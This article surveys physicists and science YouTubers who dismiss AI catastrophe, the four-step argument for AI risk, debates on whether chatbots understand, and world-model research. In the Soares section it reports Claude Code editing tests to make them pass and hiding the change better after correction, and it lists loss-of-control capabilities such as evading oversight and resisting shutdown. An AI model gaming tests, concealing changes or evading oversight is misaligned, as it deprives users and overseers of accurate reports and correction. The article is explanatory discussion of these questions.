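# Physicists and science commentators on YouTube who dismiss AI catastrophe

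## Who the commentators are and what they dispute

Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, several popular science communicators, most of them physicists by training, have told large audiences on YouTube and television that fears of an AI catastrophe are mistaken, premature or a distraction from more ordinary harms. AI catastrophe, also called existential risk from AI, here means harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best known of these speakers are Sabine Hossenfelder, Angela Collier, Sean Carroll, Michio Kaku and Neil deGrasse Tyson. They differ a good deal in what they deny, and a couple of them have said things that people who warn about AI also say.

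### The speakers

Hossenfelder received her doctorate in theoretical physics in Frankfurt in 2003 and spent some two decades in research, much of it on quantum gravity, before YouTube became her main work. Her channel had 50,000 subscribers before she returned to the platform during the pandemic, a million by 2023 (WGLT, 2023), and 1.79 million by September 2026. She became known largely for attacking her own field, especially string theory and particle physics, but AI is now one of her regular subjects. She was publishing five videos a week when Hunter (2025) interviewed her for *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*. She uses language models herself (neural networks trained to predict text, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT), and she described one that had correctly found the fault in a claim from a decades-old paper. She also said they are "not truly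 creative." Hunter writes that she is no "AI doomer". That is accurate but incomplete, because in 2024 Hossenfelder wrote that AI would soon outsmart humans, and disputed only the speed of what would follow.

Collier is a theoretical astrophysicist. The podcast episode How To Make Science Video's *like Angela Collier* lists her channel's subjects as physics, science communication and AI. Thomson, recommending the channel for the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, describes a dry speaker who talks straight to the camera for anything from 20 minutes to two hours and calls out junk science. Thomson picks out her video on Lord Kelvin, the physicist who declared commercial flight impossible, which draws a lesson about expecting experts in narrow fields to know everything. Her AI videos tend to be about products people already use. One example, included in Old Dominion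 University's *For your consideration*, a lecturer's viewing list, is "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain".

Carroll is a theoretical physicist who also teaches philosophy and hosts the podcast Mindscape. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sean Carroll* introduces him as a writer on dark energy, general relativity, quantum mechanics, God, ethics and politics. AI is only one of his interests, but in November 2023 he gave it a solo episode of about 80 minutes, *AI Thinks Different*. Carroll (2023) said he was no expert in the technical sense and had never written a language model. He thought generalists should speak up anyway, but hold their opinions only as firmly as their knowledge allows.

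Kaku, whom TechSpot identifies as a professor of theoretical physics at City College of New York and the CUNY Graduate Center, reaches people mainly as a guest on other people's programmes. AI is a side topic for him. His official website lists six appearances under artificial intelligence between September 2016 and May 2026, including one about human immortality and another partly about asteroids. The list omits his best-known remarks on chatbots, made on CNN in 2023. The December 2025 entry summarises his message on Fox News as AI being "equal parts threat and opportunity", which is milder than what he told CNN.

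Tyson, an astrophysicist, directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and hosts the programme StarTalk. In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, he and his co-hosts asked how human values might shape the technology. In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker, a science writer who wrote *More Everything Forever*, took a sceptical look at what the programme's page calls "tech-bro promises". On 17 March 2026, Tyson chaired a public debate on AI, transcribed in the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He told the audience beforehand that he had joined a class action against the AI company Anthropic over pirated copies of his books. At the end he called AI that surpasses all human intelligence "lethal" and said that no one should build it and that countries should agree by treaty not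 to. Those remarks are evidence against counting him among the commentators who dismiss AI catastrophe.

### The argument they are answering

One of Tyson's guests was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares put the case for catastrophe to a lay audience in a few minutes, so it makes a convenient version to work from. Laid out as a chain, it has four claims:

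1. AI becomes more capable than people at nearly all mental work.
2. Its aims are not reliably the ones its makers intended.
3. It gains the means to act on those aims.
4. People cannot correct it.

The first claim concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It does not exist yet, but according to Soares, companies say they are trying to build it and would then run a million copies in a data centre at much more than human speed. He thought the usual worry about giving AI weapons missed the main danger. He said that ten thousand naked humans on the savanna would work their way up to nuclear weapons without anyone's help. The companies hope to automate that general ability.

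Soares based the second claim on how developers make these systems. They train them rather than writing out the behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with drives that nobody chose. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A user asks for a program that passes certain tests, and sometimes Claude edits the tests to make them easier. The user objects, Claude agrees that this was not what the user wanted, and on the next attempt it may edit the tests again and hide the change better. (The museum's transcript attributes part of this example to another panellist, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but Schmidt goes on to argue against it.) The example is small, but it is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because a system that had only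 misunderstood the request should stop once someone explains it. Schmidt answered that the system will do all the steps if the user tells it to, and Soares replied that it "sometimes" will.

People used to assure Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system the means to act by putting it on the internet or training it to run autonomously. Developers now routinely do both. The larger step in the argument is still a conjecture. It holds that a system able to invent its own technology would transform the world as humans did, only faster, and that people would die as a side effect. Soares said explicitly that this could happen through indifference, without malice.

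The remaining issue is correction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before people lost control of it: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause such a loss of control, but adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Showing that today's chatbots are harmless therefore does not contradict Soares, who was talking about their successors.

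The conclusion depends on all four claims, so a critic needs to refute only one. But mild doubt about each claim is not enough to dismiss the risk. If someone gives each claim an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen, or just over 6 per cent, and few people would dismiss a 6 per cent chance of extinction. A critic has to show that at least one claim has a probability close to zero, and that it will stay that low as the systems improve.

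### Four kinds of dismissal

Capability scepticism is doubt that AI can do, or will soon be able to do, what people claim. In the best-known example, Kaku told CNN (2023) in August 2023 that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders" which splice together snippets of human writing from the web and cannot tell true from false. If AI can never be more than that, the chain of claims leading to catastrophe fails at the first one. But the objection holds only while the description is accurate. At Tyson's debate two and a half years later, Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches AI at the University of Pennsylvania, said that systems like Claude Code could "genuinely be competent research assistants", which does not fit Kaku's description.

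Carroll was more careful in his scepticism about AI's capabilities. He called it "completely wrong, extremely wrong" to think that anyone was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. Yet he also said that he saw nothing in human reasoning that a computer could not in principle duplicate. His objection was therefore about language models and the present, and he acknowledged that events might overtake it.

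Commentators who doubt the timing are often sceptical about capability too, but a person can doubt the timing and still accept every claim in the chain. In an interview carried in the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), Kaku said of superintelligent robots, "That's not going to happen for another hundred years, so I'm not worried". His lack of worry follows only if a danger a century away needs no preparation. The hundred-year estimate is also disputed. The podcaster Liron Shapira, introducing a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, cited an estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus that put the first AGI at 2033.

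A related doubt is about how fast AI will progress. According to Things I Know Nothing About's *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity*, Becker argued on StarTalk that exponential growth always runs into a ceiling, though this is his critics' summary. In 2024, Hossenfelder objected to the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to improve AI would set off very fast, self-feeding progress. Slower progress would bear most on the fourth claim, because it would give people more time to notice and correct a fault, although it would not improve the machine's aims.

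Risk scepticism grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could become very capable, but denies that it would cause a catastrophe. Carroll, for example, thought it "just kind of nonsense" to argue that a machine far cleverer than people could do whatever it wanted because nobody could outwit it, which he called the "God-like intelligence" argument. His main reason was that words such as intelligence, values and goals do not fit language models, so he was really disputing the second claim, about aims. To those who say that even a tiny chance of extinction should dominate our decisions, he replied that there is also a tiny chance that AI will save humanity from some other threat, such as biological warfare, nuclear war or climate change. That is a good reply to an argument from mere possibility, but it has less force against Soares, who thinks disaster is the likely result of building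 superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Other panellists at the debate were also sceptical of the risk. Schmidt said that people, not the system, set its objective, and that other AI would keep a superintelligence under control. Tyson replied, "AI controlling AI, what could go wrong?" The Columbia statistician Cynthia Rush found it hard to see how a system that is "still math at the bottom" could become so dangerous, at least in the short term. This seems the weakest of the objections. A human mind, as Tyson remarked, is at its base only neurons firing, and nobody concludes from this that humans are safe.

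The distraction claim is that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. Kaku came close to making it in 2018, when he said that "the only immediate danger is automatic killing machines", by which he meant military drones. McLean (2024), in *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI*, makes it explicitly, accusing those who warn of extinction of a lack of care for the social and environmental damage that digital technologies already do. The distraction claim neither supports nor refutes any of the four claims, because talk of extinction could be a distraction and also be correct. Showing that it distracts would require evidence about where attention and money go. Carroll also put wrong decisions about parole, hiring and health insurance ahead of extinction, but for a different reason. He thought a society that learns to regulate those uses well would be better at preventing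 the larger disaster too.

### The physicists who warn

McLean's target was a one-sentence public statement from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some computer scientists disagreed. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published the following week, calls for a discussion of realistic risks instead.

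Physicists also disagree, and some raised the alarm long before ChatGPT. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, helped found a centre to study existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. Max Tegmark of MIT, whom Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* introduces as both a physicist and an AI researcher, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the same dangers. He now wants a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Citing physicists therefore can't settle the dispute, though a physicist's training may deserve weight on a particular technical point. It is also not always clear who counts as a physicist. Hinton is a computer scientist, but he holds a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural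 networks. When his name came up at the debate, Tyson thought the prize had been for chemistry until Soares corrected him.

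## 2022 to spring 2023: Hossenfelder on longtermism and on whether chatbots understand

In late 2022 Hossenfelder made a video against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A forum user, MythOfProgress (2022), posted it on 26 December under the heading *Longterm-ism*. The video concerned AI only indirectly, but many of the people then working on AI catastrophe were longtermists, and a viewer who came away thinking longtermism absurd could easily think their warnings absurd too. In March 2023 she addressed AI directly and said she had been underrating it.

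### The longtermism video

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had published a best-selling defence of longtermism that summer, two years after his colleague Toby Ord published one. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, lists badly aligned AI and engineered pathogens as the threats longtermists consider most likely.

The case for spending money on such threats rests largely on arithmetic. *Against longtermism*, a critic's blog post, quotes an example from the longtermist literature about a donor called Shivani. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000 (10^-5), and that a quadrillion (10^15) people will live in the future if no catastrophe occurs. In expectation the grants save 10^15 × 10^-5 = 10^10 lives, and Shivani's $10,000 contribution saves 100,000 of them.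 The same $10,000 would save about three people through the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a life for roughly every $3,500.

Almost all of that advantage comes from the quadrillion. If Shivani counts only the eight billion people alive today, her $10,000 saves 0.8 of a life and malaria nets are the better buy. But the nets are less than four times better, and she would prefer the AI grants again if she thought they would lower the risk by 0.01 per cent. So a person can reject longtermism completely and still want to spend a lot on preventing an AI catastrophe, if they think the catastrophe is likely enough and the spending effective enough.

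A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A critique of longtermism by popular YouTube science channel*, quotes several of Hossenfelder's remarks on longtermism, which developed within effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited money and time. She said that longtermists "don't really care about famines or floods", because those won't lead to extinction, and that they find "a few million deaths" acceptable so long as the species survives. She was uneasy that so many of the ideas came from a handful of philosophers in and around Oxford. She also quoted Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, who wrote that how bad extinction would be depends on how we value lives that have not begun and may never begin.

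Singer's point is the strongest of these because it applies directly to the quadrillion. If failing to bring someone into existence harms nobody, most of Shivani's 100,000 lives disappear from the calculation. The forum post's author, who disliked the video, agreed that this was an important crux.

Hossenfelder also brought up Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an enormous reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet doing so seems like a mistake. Longtermists usually answer that the probabilities they work with are not tiny. Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. That answers only half of the objection, because the calculation also depends on the probability that the future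 will contain a quadrillion people, which could be very small even if the chance of extinction is large. The post's author admitted to still being confused after reading several articles for and against.

The replies under the post were mostly annoyed. One commenter called the video a "political hit job" that took offensive-sounding sentences from old papers, repeated the nastiest remarks of newspaper columnists and knocked down weak versions of longtermism. Another thought it likelier that she had read some press coverage and passed on what it said. A third reported that she had skipped MacAskill's recent work in favour of papers written before the movement was in the news. (The commenter gives the title as *Doing Good Better*, which is MacAskill's 2015 book on charity. The 2022 book is *What We Owe the Future*.)

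The complaint about weak versions is fair in places. Hossenfelder told viewers that if they had ever put away a bag of chips to improve their chances of having more children, and so of populating the galaxy, they were longtermists. The post's author replied that longtermism doesn't ask people to go out of their way to have children. The joke is silly, but it mocks a real feature of Shivani's calculation, which treats a life that never starts as a loss.

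One commenter on the forum defended her line about famines and floods as an accurate description of those in the community who simply maximise expected value. Others replied that giving a problem lower priority is different from not caring about it. The arithmetic supports the defender. If 10^15 lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves an expected ten million lives, so anyone who always chooses the larger total should accept millions of deaths to achieve it. The milder view, that the far future is one key priority among several, doesn't imply this. According to the commenter who called the video a hit job, Hossenfelder more or less endorsed the milder view in the last minute, saying that it makes sense to protect the long-term future but that we also have to protect people alive now and the environment. Her mistake was to present the extreme position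 as the whole of longtermism.

The post's author worried that thousands of viewers would dismiss the subject without looking into it. In the thread that MythOfProgress started, for example, a user called caltrek wrote that longtermism, "especially as described by Sabine", should be "trashed". But caltrek then looked up the Future of Life Institute, which Hossenfelder had mentioned, and found that its website gave a decidedly different impression from hers. MythOfProgress went further and contrasted "theoretical" dangers, such as AI taking over the world, with "credible" ones such as climate change and nuclear war. Justifying that contrast requires an argument about AI, which none of the objections that her critics on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed provides. Soares's argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because most of the people he expects to die are already alive.

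### A change of mind about chatbots

On 11 March 2023 Hossenfelder published a video called "I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain." AlexDeM (2023) copied her description of the video into *Sabine Hossenfelder*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. In it, she wrote that she used to think today's AIs were "actually pretty dumb" but had recently changed her mind and now believed "they do understand some of what they do, if not very much". The following account of her argument relies on two machine-made summaries of the video, TwinMind's *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain* and one by Summify. Both give the same main argument, but most of the detailed examples appear only in TwinMind's.

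She began with the best-known argument that machines can't understand. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and passes back others as the rules direct. The people outside think he speaks fluent Chinese, though he doesn't know a word of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols according to rules without understanding what they mean.

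The two stock objections are that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese, though Searle is only a component of it, and that the room lacks the sights and sounds that tie words to things. Hossenfelder thought both missed the point. She compared the room to quantum mechanics, in her own field, which also gives its users a rulebook of equations. Physicists often use a computer to work through the equations and get correct predictions, but they still argue about what the equations mean. A viewer in the forum thread *Searle's "Chinese Room"* took her central claim to be that chatbots understand language at least to the extent that people understand quantum mechanics when they use it to predict the results of experiments.

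Her main argument relied on the difference between memorising a list and learning a pattern. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to ten can tell you that seven eights are 56. You can test whether the child understands multiplication by asking for a product that is not in the table, such as 13 times 17. A rulebook that only lists questions and answers fails this test, but a neural network can pass it because it learns patterns from its training examples and applies them to new cases.

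*Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, strengthens the point about lists by arguing that a lookup table big enough to hold a conversation could not physically exist. A rough calculation supports this. If a chatbot works with 50,000 words and word-pieces, there are 50,000^18 possible messages of only 18 pieces, or about 4 × 10^84, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but chatbots also cope with messages far longer than 18 pieces. An objector replied that a lookup table can be compressed. That's true, but compressing it that much requires exploiting the regularities in it, and then it is no longer a mere list.

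Mind Matters (2024) took the opposite view, that nothing essential has changed since Searle. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a simple table of probabilities, called a Markov generator, can produce half-coherent text, and Mind Matters treats language models as the same kind of thing. Both pick a likely next word, but their mechanisms are very different. A Markov generator stores which words followed which short sequences, so it cannot predict what follows a sequence it has not stored, whereas a language model computes a prediction for any sequence.

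The difference between a list and a pattern does not refute Searle, because his rulebook can contain any program. In principle, he could sit in the room with a printout of a language model's billions of numbers, do all the multiplications by hand and still not know Chinese. Hossenfelder reaches a different conclusion because she defines understanding differently.

Hossenfelder defined understanding something as having a useful model of it. The model has to be inside whoever or whatever understands, be reasonably correct, and be usable for answering questions about the real thing. Her example was a model of a cow as something that has four legs, moos, gives milk and stands in meadows. She used the mathematical term isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the parts of the model and the parts of the thing. A strict isomorphism is too high a standard, because nobody's idea of a cow matches the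 cow in every part. But the idea of matching parts explains how understanding can come in degrees, and therefore how a chatbot could understand *part* of what it says.

Some philosophers of science hold similar views. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *Henk De Regt*, the philosopher gives an account of understanding that requires no subjective awareness. He is working with others on a benchmark that would apply to both humans and machines. Unlike Hossenfelder, he doesn't require that what one understands be true. This has some appeal, because Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that engineers who use it to send probes to Saturn understand nothing about gravity.

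Whether her definition is right depends partly on what one wants the word for. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* holds that the Chinese Room proved nothing useful or conclusive about AI, and also asks what "understand" means. If it means having a conscious grasp of meaning, no test of a chatbot's answers could settle whether it understands. Hossenfelder treated consciousness as a separate question. According to TwinMind's summary, she thought that the brain has no magic ingredient and that computers will eventually be conscious, but that nobody yet knows how to recognise consciousness in one. If understanding means having a usable model, researchers can look for the model. This second sense is more useful in a debate about danger, because a system needs a usable model of the world to carry out a plan in it, whether or not it is conscious.

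Many specialists disagreed with her, then and later. Ten days after her video, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer published a survey of the dispute. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand*, Krakauer compares language models to an abacus, which can extend our intelligence but should not be mistaken for something that understands. The survey also discusses people's tendency to attribute understanding to any machine that shows a hint of human language. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a public debate on the question two years later. Emily Bender, who with her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, faced Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author on a paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in one.

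*Against LLM Reductionism* objects to the common claim that a language model is "just" matching patterns or "just" looking things up. People mean different things by this, and it leaves listeners with the impression that language models aren't really improving. Kaku's comparison of chatbots to a tape recorder, five months after Hossenfelder's video, is an example. Hossenfelder's account allows a more precise complaint, because one can ask which models the system has and which it lacks.

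### Windsor and Toronto

Hossenfelder pointed out that image generators of the time drew people with three arms, and shoelaces that looked right until one tried to follow them. She put this down to training on flat pictures, which had not given the programs a three-dimensional model of a body. She thought text was even worse to train on, because people invented language to exchange information about the models they already have in their heads, so it leaves most of those models out.

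As a test case, she asked ChatGPT whether Windsor in the United Kingdom or Toronto in Canada was further north. It correctly gave the latitudes as 51.5° north for Windsor and 43.7° north for Toronto, but then said that Toronto was further north. She concluded that ChatGPT had learned how words relate to one another but had no model of the Earth as an object in space. She thought such a model would make the error easy to fix.

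This seems hasty, because ChatGPT's mistake was in comparing two numbers. Once the latitudes are given, people can answer the question without a globe, as long as they know that a larger latitude is further north in the northern hemisphere and that 51.5 is more than 43.7.

AlexDeM repeated the test with London in place of Windsor, with a more informative result. ChatGPT again gave both latitudes and chose Toronto. When AlexDeM asked how it had reached that conclusion, it correctly explained that a higher latitude is further north and said that London was therefore the more northerly city. AlexDeM pointed out the contradiction, and ChatGPT apologised and went back to Toronto. It chose Toronto once more before AlexDeM told it to compare the numbers, and then it settled on London. ChatGPT could state the rule and apply it, but not reliably. That fits Hossenfelder's phrase "part of what they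 say" quite well, though not for the reason she gave.

The model may have answered wrongly because Ontario also has a Windsor and a London, both south of Toronto. In text that mentions either name together with Toronto, the name often refers to the Canadian city. Canada's reputation for cold would also favor the wrong answer. If this explanation is correct, Hossenfelder was right that associations between words had overridden the geography. This is a guess, and testing it would require examining the model's internals.

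AlexDeM also complained that the test was not a controlled experiment, because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random. A single answer is weak evidence of what a system can do. But a person who understood latitude well wouldn't give different answers on different attempts, so the inconsistency suggests that something was missing from ChatGPT's understanding.

The same mistake would be surprising in a leading model today. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, three days after the video, and developers have since trained models to work through intermediate steps and check them before answering, which ChatGPT failed to do here. The right answer would not prove that a model has an internal globe, though, because it can be found by comparing two numbers. Hossenfelder also set ChatGPT a trick question in quantum mechanics, asking what happens to one of two entangled particles if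 you flip the spin of the other. Nothing happens to it, but ChatGPT got this wrong. Chatbots have since become far better at physics, so this mistake is also a poor guide to what they can do now.

### Looking for the model inside

Hossenfelder conceded that questions and answers alone can't distinguish a system with a model from one with an enormous lookup table. But she argued that we know how neural networks come about and that they aren't lookup tables, so they must have a model of their subject somewhere in their internal numbers. That conclusion is too strong, because a network could also rely on a large collection of rough rules of thumb that don't form a model. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internals for a world model, a representation of how things are and behave that the network can use for new questions.

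The classic attempt used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves and never showed it a board or told it the rules. They then trained a second, much simpler program, which succeeded in reading the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. *Does AI Understand the World*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this activity appeared to capture the current board position and the legal moves. Li and colleagues also altered the activity to represent a different position, and Othello-GPT began to predict moves that were legal in that position. This result matters most for Hossenfelder's definition because it is evidence that the network used an internal model of the board and didn't merely contain one.

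Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network had nothing else to learn, so the result is only limited evidence that a chatbot understands the world. The DeepLearning.AI letter nevertheless expresses "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. Its evidence is that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. That is suggestive, but it is again evidence from behaviour.

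Later in 2023, Wes Gurnee and the physicist Max Tegmark ran a test relevant to the Windsor example. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they fed place names to Meta's Llama 2 models and used a simple linear formula to extract approximate latitudes and longitudes from the models' internal activity. The models had learned from text alone, so text carries more geography than Hossenfelder supposed, although the result doesn't show that the models can use these coordinates to reason about geography.

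Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to showing such use in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an intermediate step in which the model represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento, whereas a list of questions and answers would have no intermediate step to replace.

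Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the most instructive negative results. In 2024 they trained a model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid routes almost every time, but when they reconstructed the street map its answers implied, the map contained streets that could not exist. The model also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) they trained a network on the orbits of planets, which it predicted well. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, the law of gravity its answers implied was nonsense and varied between samples of data.

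The researchers built these small models for their experiments, so the findings don't carry over directly to the largest chatbots. They do show that good predictions don't prove a system has a good model of the world, an inference that tempts both sides of the argument. Carroll, who later in 2023 took the opposite view from Hossenfelder on world models, could cite the taxi rides, and she could cite Othello. A system with a patchy map can give correct directions for a very long time and then fail when a road closes, so the claim that AI will outdo people at nearly all mental work depends on how well the models handle unfamiliar situations.

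## Summer 2023: Collier's claim that AI does not exist, and the charge of distraction

In the summer of 2023 Angela Collier released an hour-long video called "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway". Hossenfelder had told her viewers in March that chatbots understand part of what they say. Collier thought people were already too ready to believe such claims, and that believing them would do a lot of damage. This account relies on the video's description and two written responses, one by an admirer and one by a data scientist who disagreed with parts of the video.

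None of the three mentions extinction. As far as they show, Collier did not argue that an AI catastrophe is impossible, or discuss the question at all. The ruin in her title means bad decisions about loans and medicine, lost wages and a flood of ugly pictures. A viewer who takes the video as a rebuttal of the extinction warnings is relying on the first half of its title.

### What Collier argued

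The description, which the viewing list *For your consideration* reproduces, begins, "AI tools are helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations." Four complaints follow: AI doesn't exist, it has "no fidelity," its results are biased because developers build it on biased data, and nobody should use it to make decisions.

The data scientist, who works in lending, replied in *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* and agreed with the first complaint. Researchers use "AI" as the name of a field. It includes machine learning, in which a program sets some of its own parameters from data, and machine learning includes deep learning, which uses large neural networks. The field also includes programs that don't learn, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe by hand-written rules. Most people who hear "AI" imagine something much narrower, closer to AGI, and that did not exist. According to the data scientist,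 professionals are no more careful with the word, since they use it for systems they are about to build and stop using it once those systems are built.

Bender (2026) makes a scholarly version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. She traces it to a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. One of the colleagues was Claude Shannon, and critics still compare chatbots with his table of word probabilities.

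"AI does not exist" can mean that the label is bad or that nobody has built AGI. The complaint about the label is reasonable but doesn't affect the danger, since a chatbot would do the same things under another name. The claim about AGI was true in 2023, but it left open how long that would last. The data scientist didn't expect AGI soon, but added, "I don't know the future."

The slogan can also mislead people. Collier's admirer, in a blog post called *AI Doesn't Exist*, went on to claim that an AI system can respond only with alternatives its programmers have defined. This is wrong about neural networks, because nobody writes their responses in advance. If the claim were right, it would be very reassuring, because Soares's case for catastrophe depends on developers being unable to choose a system's behaviour line by line.

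Collier's most useful example is a program that learns to recognise cats. If you want it to recognise artistic depictions of cats too, you might add stuffed toys and glass sculptures to its training pictures. Later you show it a glass beaker, and it classifies the beaker as a cat. Collier presented this as a mistake that only a computer would make. The data scientist thought people make similar mistakes all the time, because we also learn most words from examples that someone points out to us. That's true of toddlers, who will call a horse a dog. But an adult who has seen a shelf of glass cats doesn't start to wonder whether beakers are cats, because adults know that the sculptures only represent cats.

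The beaker also illustrates how misalignment could arise. The programmer wanted the program to learn "cat", but it learned something closer to "cat, or shiny transparent thing". Both rules give the right answer for every training picture, so nobody would notice the difference until someone tested the program on a picture of a beaker. People who warn about AI catastrophe worry that a much more capable system could learn the wrong aim in the same way. Collier didn't draw this conclusion, but her example supports Soares's claim about unintended aims.

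Her medical example concerned skin conditions, which can look different on dark and light skin. Doctors learn mostly from photographs of white patients, and a program that learns from similar photographs will also have trouble recognizing these conditions on dark skin. The data scientist accepted this but pointed out that the problem starts with people. Methods for correcting the bias exist but are difficult to apply, whether to doctors or to programs.

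Her conclusion that AI should not make decisions is too broad. A program's error rate means little until you compare it with the alternative. The data scientist wrote that human underwriters can discriminate, commit fraud or misrepresent their reasons. But a program is worse in one respect, because a biased doctor sees a few thousand patients, while a biased model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it.

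Collier seems to have used "no fidelity" to mean that nothing ties a chatbot's output to the truth. As her admirer retells it, a pupil asks ChatGPT for an essay on Pocahontas and reads on the second page that Pocahontas could talk to trees and had a raccoon for a best friend. The program has mixed up the history with the Disney film. A leading model would be unlikely to make that mistake now. The admirer compared this example with a real case, in which a court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited six court decisions that didn't exist. ChatGPT could do harm in that case only because professionals trusted it, and such trust was Collier's main worry.

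### The mortgage error

About 28 minutes into the video, Collier said banks must have a person check mortgage applications, and she showed an excerpt from a regulator's press release. The data scientist called the claim "completely untrue" and said the excerpt didn't support it.

The release that fits this description came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) on 26 May 2022. It concerns a lender's duty to give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons, however complicated the lender's model is. It contains nothing about a human check. The CFPB even acknowledged that law-abiding lenders had "long used advanced computational methods" and had managed to explain their decisions.

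The legal document behind the release is the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the rules it interprets, a lender can't just tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score. It must name the main factors the model used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. Some lenders use a second program to explain the model's decisions, and they must be able to confirm that its explanations are accurate. The rules require accurate reasons whether a person or a model makes the decision, so a lender with no human underwriters can comply.

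Collier was closer to the truth about mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, part of the US housing department (HUD). Lenders must score most applications for these loans with a standard algorithm. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* explains that the result is either "Accept" or "Refer". A qualified underwriter must assess every application marked "Refer", and a lender may not accept or refuse any of these loans on the score alone, but an "Accept" normally needs no manual review. "Completely untrue" was therefore a little too strong, because US rules require a person to review some applications, though far fewer than Collier claimed.

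The mistake matters because it made the danger Collier was warning about, automated decisions about people's lives, look further off than it was. Such decisions would be mainly a future threat if the law required a person to check every mortgage, but the data scientist wrote that lenders already used machine learning widely, with no human deciding individual applications.

Another example that the data scientist ridiculed was stronger. Collier imagined someone who can't open a bank account because an algorithm has confused them with a fraudster of the same name. The data scientist found this "incredibly unlikely" and replied that lending is about estimating probabilities. But confusing two people with the same name has nothing to do with estimating whether someone will repay a loan, and it does happen. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, a credit bureau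 had flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Its software, far cruder than anything people now call AI, compared only their first and last names with a government list. A car dealer believed the result and refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car.

The data scientist had first found Collier through her video on Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of catching a source's mistakes on a familiar subject and then trusting it on an unfamiliar one, and noticed the irony. The reply also contains a mistake outside its author's field. In defence of AI music, it cites a successful lawsuit by Marvin Gaye's heirs against Ed Sheeran. Sheeran had won that May, in a case brought by the heirs of Gaye's co-writer. Gaye's family won a different case, against Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams.

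### The prediction about jobs

Collier predicted that AI would be too inaccurate to replace workers, but that some companies would try it anyway and then hire people back as contractors or at lower pay. The data scientist thought the prediction sounded about right but was overconfident, and suggested that people could also lose work if a company's customers found a chatbot's output good enough to use it directly instead of paying the company.

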